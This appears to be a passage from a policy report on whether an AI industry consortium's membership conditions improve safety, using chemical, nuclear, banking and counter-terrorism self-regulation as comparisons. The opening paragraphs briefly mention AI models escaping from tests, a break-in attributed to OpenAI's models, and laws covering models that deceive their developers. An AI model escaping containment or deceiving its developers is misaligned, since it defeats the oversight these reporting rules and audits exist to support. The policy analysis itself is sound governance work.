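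Members seem to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on people misusing their models. It found no such reports from xAI or Mistral, and no commitment by either to notify governments of serious incidents. Chinese rules require companies to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, but these reports don't give the public a record of failed safety tests.

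The Forum probably doesn't deserve much credit for this openness. Its sharing agreement covers private warnings between members, not public disclosure, and OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of incidents. Hugging Face also announced the break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, so people might have learned of it even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

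New reporting laws will only partly fill the gap. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws cover death or injury caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. If a model escapes from a test and copies some files without hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it under either law.

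The Forum could collect better figures by requiring members to report how many high-risk tests they run and how many escapes they find. That would show whether members' tests were becoming safer. Researchers would still need the same figures from companies outside the Forum to find out whether membership was the reason.

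## What membership conditions did in other industries

Six companies are too few to show whether the Frontier Model Forum's conditions change what members do. Older industries offer longer histories, and one of them, the chemical industry, has thousands of workplaces to compare. The main American chemical trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it compulsory for members. US law requires chemical plants to report toxic emissions whether or not their owners belong to the association, so economists can compare members with non-members.

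### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with six codes listing more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

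The codes required firms to have certain processes but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association had a policy of removing firms that persistently ignored the codes but had never removed one, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Forum's safety condition also doesn't specify a level of safety.

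King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit in a given year, and compared this with the plant's actual emissions to measure how much more or less it polluted than similar plants. They then averaged the results for each firm's plants and tested whether members improved faster than other firms.

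Members already emitted more than expected for their size and products when they joined, and they tended to make products that cause more pollution. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Worse polluters were therefore more likely to join, which is the opposite of the selection effect that probably explains much of the Forum members' lead on safety scores.

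Members also improved slightly more slowly than nonmembers. They fell behind by 0.045 units a year on King and Lenox's scale, while firms' yearly improvement typically varied by about 0.4 units. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study. None of their tests showed members improving faster.

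Compared with the years before Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. The programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it, and members may already have made the easy reductions. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had little to do with membership.

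Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the selection effect. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. A firm joins with all its plants at once, so they partly used pressures at a firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would join. For instance, if local regulators push Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and if it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Any later change in Louisiana is then more likely to come from membership than from conditions there.

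By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline.

The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% cut to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may be wrong for a company that shares engineers between sites. But neither version shows evidence of a substantial reduction.

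An environmental programme could increase pollution if it reassured people who would otherwise have complained. King and Lenox compared membership to a smoke screen, because it made clean and dirty firms look alike and gave both some protection after an accident. The chemical industry's programme may also have reassured investors. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. The members seem to have repaired their shared reputation without cutting pollution any faster than non-members.

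### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

Responsible Care may have worked better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same 14 years and found 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

Members' plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants differed in ways that could make accidents more likely, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated how many accidents those plants would have had outside the programme. They used the fact that the law already required some firms to cut certain air pollutants. The programme's pollution code would cost these firms little extra, which made joining cheaper, and the legal requirement had no obvious connection with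 workplace accidents.

The table gives their estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year. The rates come from a presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| Type of accident | Without membership | With membership | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Related to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
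| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not statistically significant) |

The first row implies that membership prevented 69% of accidents, but the numbers can't all be right. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so they can't happen more often, yet the estimated rate without membership is 6.70 in the second row and 4.31 in the first. The two larger reductions were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually use.

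A simpler method, which compares members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That is a cut of about 29%, from an estimated 2.25 without the programme to the members' actual rate of 1.59. This estimate is more believable than 69%, though it adjusts only for differences that the researchers could measure. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the number is unknown.

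Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results for accidents and pollution to what each improvement costs a firm and what the firm gains. Chief executives had to sign annual safety reports and face their peers at quarterly regional meetings, which made them focus more on safety. That focus costs a firm little, and preventing accidents saves money on insurance and lawsuits. Workers also want to avoid accidents. But cutting emissions can mean rebuilding part of a plant, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals, so a firm might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

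If the same is true of AI, the Forum should have the most influence where safety also benefits the member. A company that learns how thieves steal model weights has a strong reason to use the information. It has much less reason to delay a profitable launch because other members think the model needs more testing.

Even the effect on accidents may have faded. In a draft of a later study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

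### What outside audits added

Responsible Care had no independent audits for about its first 15 years. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

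The association approved independent certification in 2002. It was facing criticism from researchers at the time, and its representatives cited the new outside checks when replying to King and Lenox's findings, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Certification became compulsory from 2005, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and certificates lasted three years.

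Two studies then tested whether the audits had made a difference by comparing the change at members' plants with the change elsewhere in the industry. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement.

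The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They confirmed that a company had a system for setting goals and assessing its progress, but the standard set no limit on emissions. Much of the programme had also become law, so auditing those parts couldn't be expected to change much. In an earlier draft, Vidovic and colleagues note that regulations covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

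Audits look more useful in studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. A plant needs an outside audit to be certified, though the auditor's findings stay private. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American plants and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 plants, Potoski and Prakash found that certification also improved compliance with clean-air law. Other researchers' results are mixed, and one team found a weak negative effect on emissions.

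The chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, yet audits seem to help under ISO 14001 and not under the association's programme. This may be because plants choose ISO 14001, whereas the association imposed audits on every member. Potoski and Prakash tried to adjust for this, but plants that volunteer may still be more willing to improve. Another possible reason is that a plant seeking ISO 14001 often has to build a management system from nothing, while the chemical companies already had one and certification added only an audit. If so, the benefit comes mostly from building the system, and a consortium that audits companies with mature safety teams should expect less improvement from the audits.

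### Expulsion and the kind of firm that joins

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, for chemical manufacturers, chemical distributors, textile makers, and forestry and paper companies. Their results suggest that programmes without a believable threat of expulsion attract the more polluting firms, which have the most to gain from a good name they haven't earned. The worst polluters were less inclined to join where an association had shown that it would remove members, as the forestry and paper association had.

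A careless firm that expects to be publicly expelled may therefore decide not to apply, because expulsion would hurt its reputation more than staying outside. The threat has to be believable, though, and a trade association that depends on its members' fees has a reason not to expel them.

Four programmes are a small sample, and the industries differ in many other ways, so expulsion may not be the whole explanation. Excluding polluters also doesn't reduce their emissions, so an association could consist entirely of low-emitting companies without having changed what any company emits.

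### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear operators accepted much stricter conditions. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees described what followed in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' fear that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

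INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work and read their procedures. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it began to reveal them at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew its rating.

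A poor rating also costs money. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires all reactor operators to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, so each utility has a financial interest in how the others run their reactors.

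These pressures didn't always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure became much more effective after the shutdown. INPO took its criticisms of the owner's recovery plans to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

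INPO has also used the regulator deliberately. According to King and Lenox, it twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored INPO's private advice knew it might soon have to deal with the NRC, which could close its plant.

Safety records improved after INPO began work. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But all the utilities joined at about the same time, so there were no American non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason the effect of such programmes is hard to measure in concentrated industries.

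Factors other than INPO could also explain the improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Unplanned shutdowns also cost utilities a lot of money, which gave them a reason to avoid shutdowns even without inspections. Rees's best evidence comes from particular plants, where he could trace how a bad assessment led managers to act. This evidence makes it likely that INPO caused some of the improvement, but it can't show how much.

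Inspections also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been developing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks tried to use membership conditions to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, with much less success. In April 2021, 43 of them launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations support. A bank joined when its chief executive signed a commitment to bring the emissions from its lending and investments to net zero by 2050. It then had 18 months to publish its first targets for 2030, focused on the most polluting sectors, and had to report progress every year.

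These conditions were more specific than the Forum's and still applied after a bank joined, but a bank could meet the deadlines by publishing targets, regardless of how it lent. The Alliance grew to more than 140 members.

In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez used official records to study bank lending in 19 European countries. The largest banks, and those that already lent most to heavily polluting industries, were the most likely to make a climate commitment, a pattern similar to that of Responsible Care. Banks that made a commitment also received better ratings for environmental and social responsibility.

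The committed banks did lend less to the sectors they had targeted, but so did banks that had made no commitment. Sastry and colleagues could rule out a cut of more than 2.6% relative to those other banks. Companies were also no more likely to set their own climate targets after their bank made a commitment, as they might have been if banks had kept lending but persuaded borrowers to change. The study covers only the first few years, and loans can take a long time to run out, so it could have missed later effects.

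The Alliance didn't last long enough for anyone to find out. Republican politicians in the United States had accused members of conspiring against fossil fuel companies, and several state attorneys general were investigating. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five largest American banks had followed by 7 January. The big Canadian banks left that month, and several Japanese ones soon after.

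In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules so that banks could align their targets with limiting global warming to "well below" 2°C instead of 1.5°C. Three large banks, HSBC, Barclays and UBS, still left that summer, and the Alliance closed in October.

The departures show that members had little reason to stay. Banks could leave without losing insurance or any customers they needed, but if they stayed they risked lawsuits and the loss of business with some American states. Each departure also made membership less valuable to the remaining banks. The conditions may still have had some effect, since many banks said they would keep their own climate targets.

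At least one committed member had left much earlier because the conditions were too weak. GLS Bank, a German ethical bank, left in 2023 because other members were still financing new fossil fuel projects. When a body keeps careless members, committed ones may leave because they don't want to be listed alongside them.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to share sensitive information about a common danger, which makes it the closest precedent for the Frontier Model Forum. It later became an independent non-profit. Members contribute to a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one company identifies a video, the others can find copies on their own services without passing the video around.

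GIFCT publishes its entry criteria. An applicant must ban terrorist content in its terms of service, be able to act on reports from users, and publish regular transparency reports about what it removes. It must also publicly commit to human rights. Outsiders can check most of this on the company's website, whereas applicants to the Frontier Model Forum show much of their evidence only to the Forum.

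Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works with small platforms, advises applicants that don't yet qualify on things like writing clear rules and producing a first transparency report. Some companies may therefore improve before they join, but nobody has published an estimate of how many would have made the same changes anyway.

The criteria haven't settled every argument about admission. In 2024 WIRED reported that the board, which the founding companies controlled, had blocked TikTok's attempt to join. Those companies compete with TikTok for users and advertising, but they may also have had honest doubts about sharing sensitive data with a Chinese-owned company. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, and the Frontier Model Forum would face the same suspicion if it turned down Moonshot or DeepSeek.

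It is also unclear what would cause a member to lose its place. Twitter, a founding member of GIFCT, stayed in the group after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, renamed it X and dismissed many of the people who dealt with harmful content. Published entry criteria give applicants a fair idea of what to expect, but they don't ensure that a founding member would still meet them.

### Which features could work for AI companies

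The programmes that improved their members' conduct did more than set membership conditions. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, judge compliance impartially and often bring in third parties to judge it. The table compares the cases on these points.

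| Programme | Who checks members | What a firm loses by leaving | Government behind it | Evidence of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care, before audits | The members themselves | Some reputation | Weak link | Probably fewer accidents, no cut in pollution |
| Responsible Care, with audits | Outside auditors | Some reputation | Weak link | No further effect found |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Its certificate | Weak link | Mostly lower emissions, but mixed |
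| INPO | INPO staff and peers | Insurance and the industry's trust | Regulator can close plants | Large improvement, no comparison group |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Mostly self-reporting | Little | None, and some officials hostile | No effect on lending found |
| GIFCT | Staff review applicants | Shared database | Weak link | No comparative study |

INPO differs from the others in several ways, so we can't tell from its record which feature mattered most. The results for Responsible Care's audits suggest that outside checks aren't enough by themselves.

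An AI consortium could introduce outside checks fairly easily, but it would have to decide what the inspectors should examine. AI has no measure comparable to the pounds of emissions that chemical plants report or the shutdowns that nuclear operators can count. An auditor might therefore only confirm that a company has a safety framework and a review committee, a kind of check that made no visible difference in the chemical industry. The outside auditors that six AI companies have promised the White House could easily end up doing only that kind of check.

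INPO's inspectors watch people work and form an expert judgement, without needing a single agreed number. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more like this than like a chemical audit. But INPO has been able to borrow inspectors from other utilities because most of them, especially in its early years, were local monopolies that didn't compete. OpenAI would be unlikely to welcome a team of Google engineers, so an AI consortium would need inspectors from outside the industry. Few people outside its member companies have the necessary skills.

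Expulsion would be harder for the Forum to adopt. If each member pays about $500,000 a year, the Forum would lose a sixth of its dues by expelling one. Its directors would also be judging a competitor. Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that the authorities won't accept "self-regulation" designed to exclude innovative rivals. Clear rules and a fair hearing would reduce the antitrust risk.

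Expelling an AI company could also make the public less safe. The company would stop receiving warnings about jailbreaks and threats, while millions of people kept using its models. A consortium could instead keep sending warnings to a careless member but take away its vote or publish the inspectors' criticism. These penalties are milder, so members are more likely to impose them.

A firm must also have something to lose. The nuclear insurer makes utilities join INPO, but no insurer can make an AI company join the Forum, and a large developer can pay for most accidents itself. Legislators could change this by requiring developers to carry insurance against severe harm. Insurers would then want to know which companies were careful, though they would struggle to set a price with so few past disasters. Shared liability like that under the Price-Anderson Act would give AI companies a stronger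 reason to inspect one another, but it would be unfair to careful companies unless they could do something about careless ones.

Members of a body with few firms have more trouble hiding a poor record, but they are also harder to replace. If Google and OpenAI left the Forum, the remaining members would have the same problem as the banks that stayed in the Alliance, so they might loosen the rules to keep the two firms from leaving.

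The feature AI companies in the United States most clearly lack is a regulator like the NRC, which can close a reactor. California can only fine developers that break their own safety frameworks, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but has no known power to stop a release. Governments can also discourage companies from acting together, as American politicians did with the banks, and President Trump has already threatened AI companies that try to slow down together.

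An AI consortium could adopt part of INPO's arrangement without a new law. Members could agree in advance that if inspectors found a serious danger at a member company and the company didn't fix it by a set date, the inspectors would send their assessment to the government. Officials might do nothing with it, but the company couldn't be sure of that.
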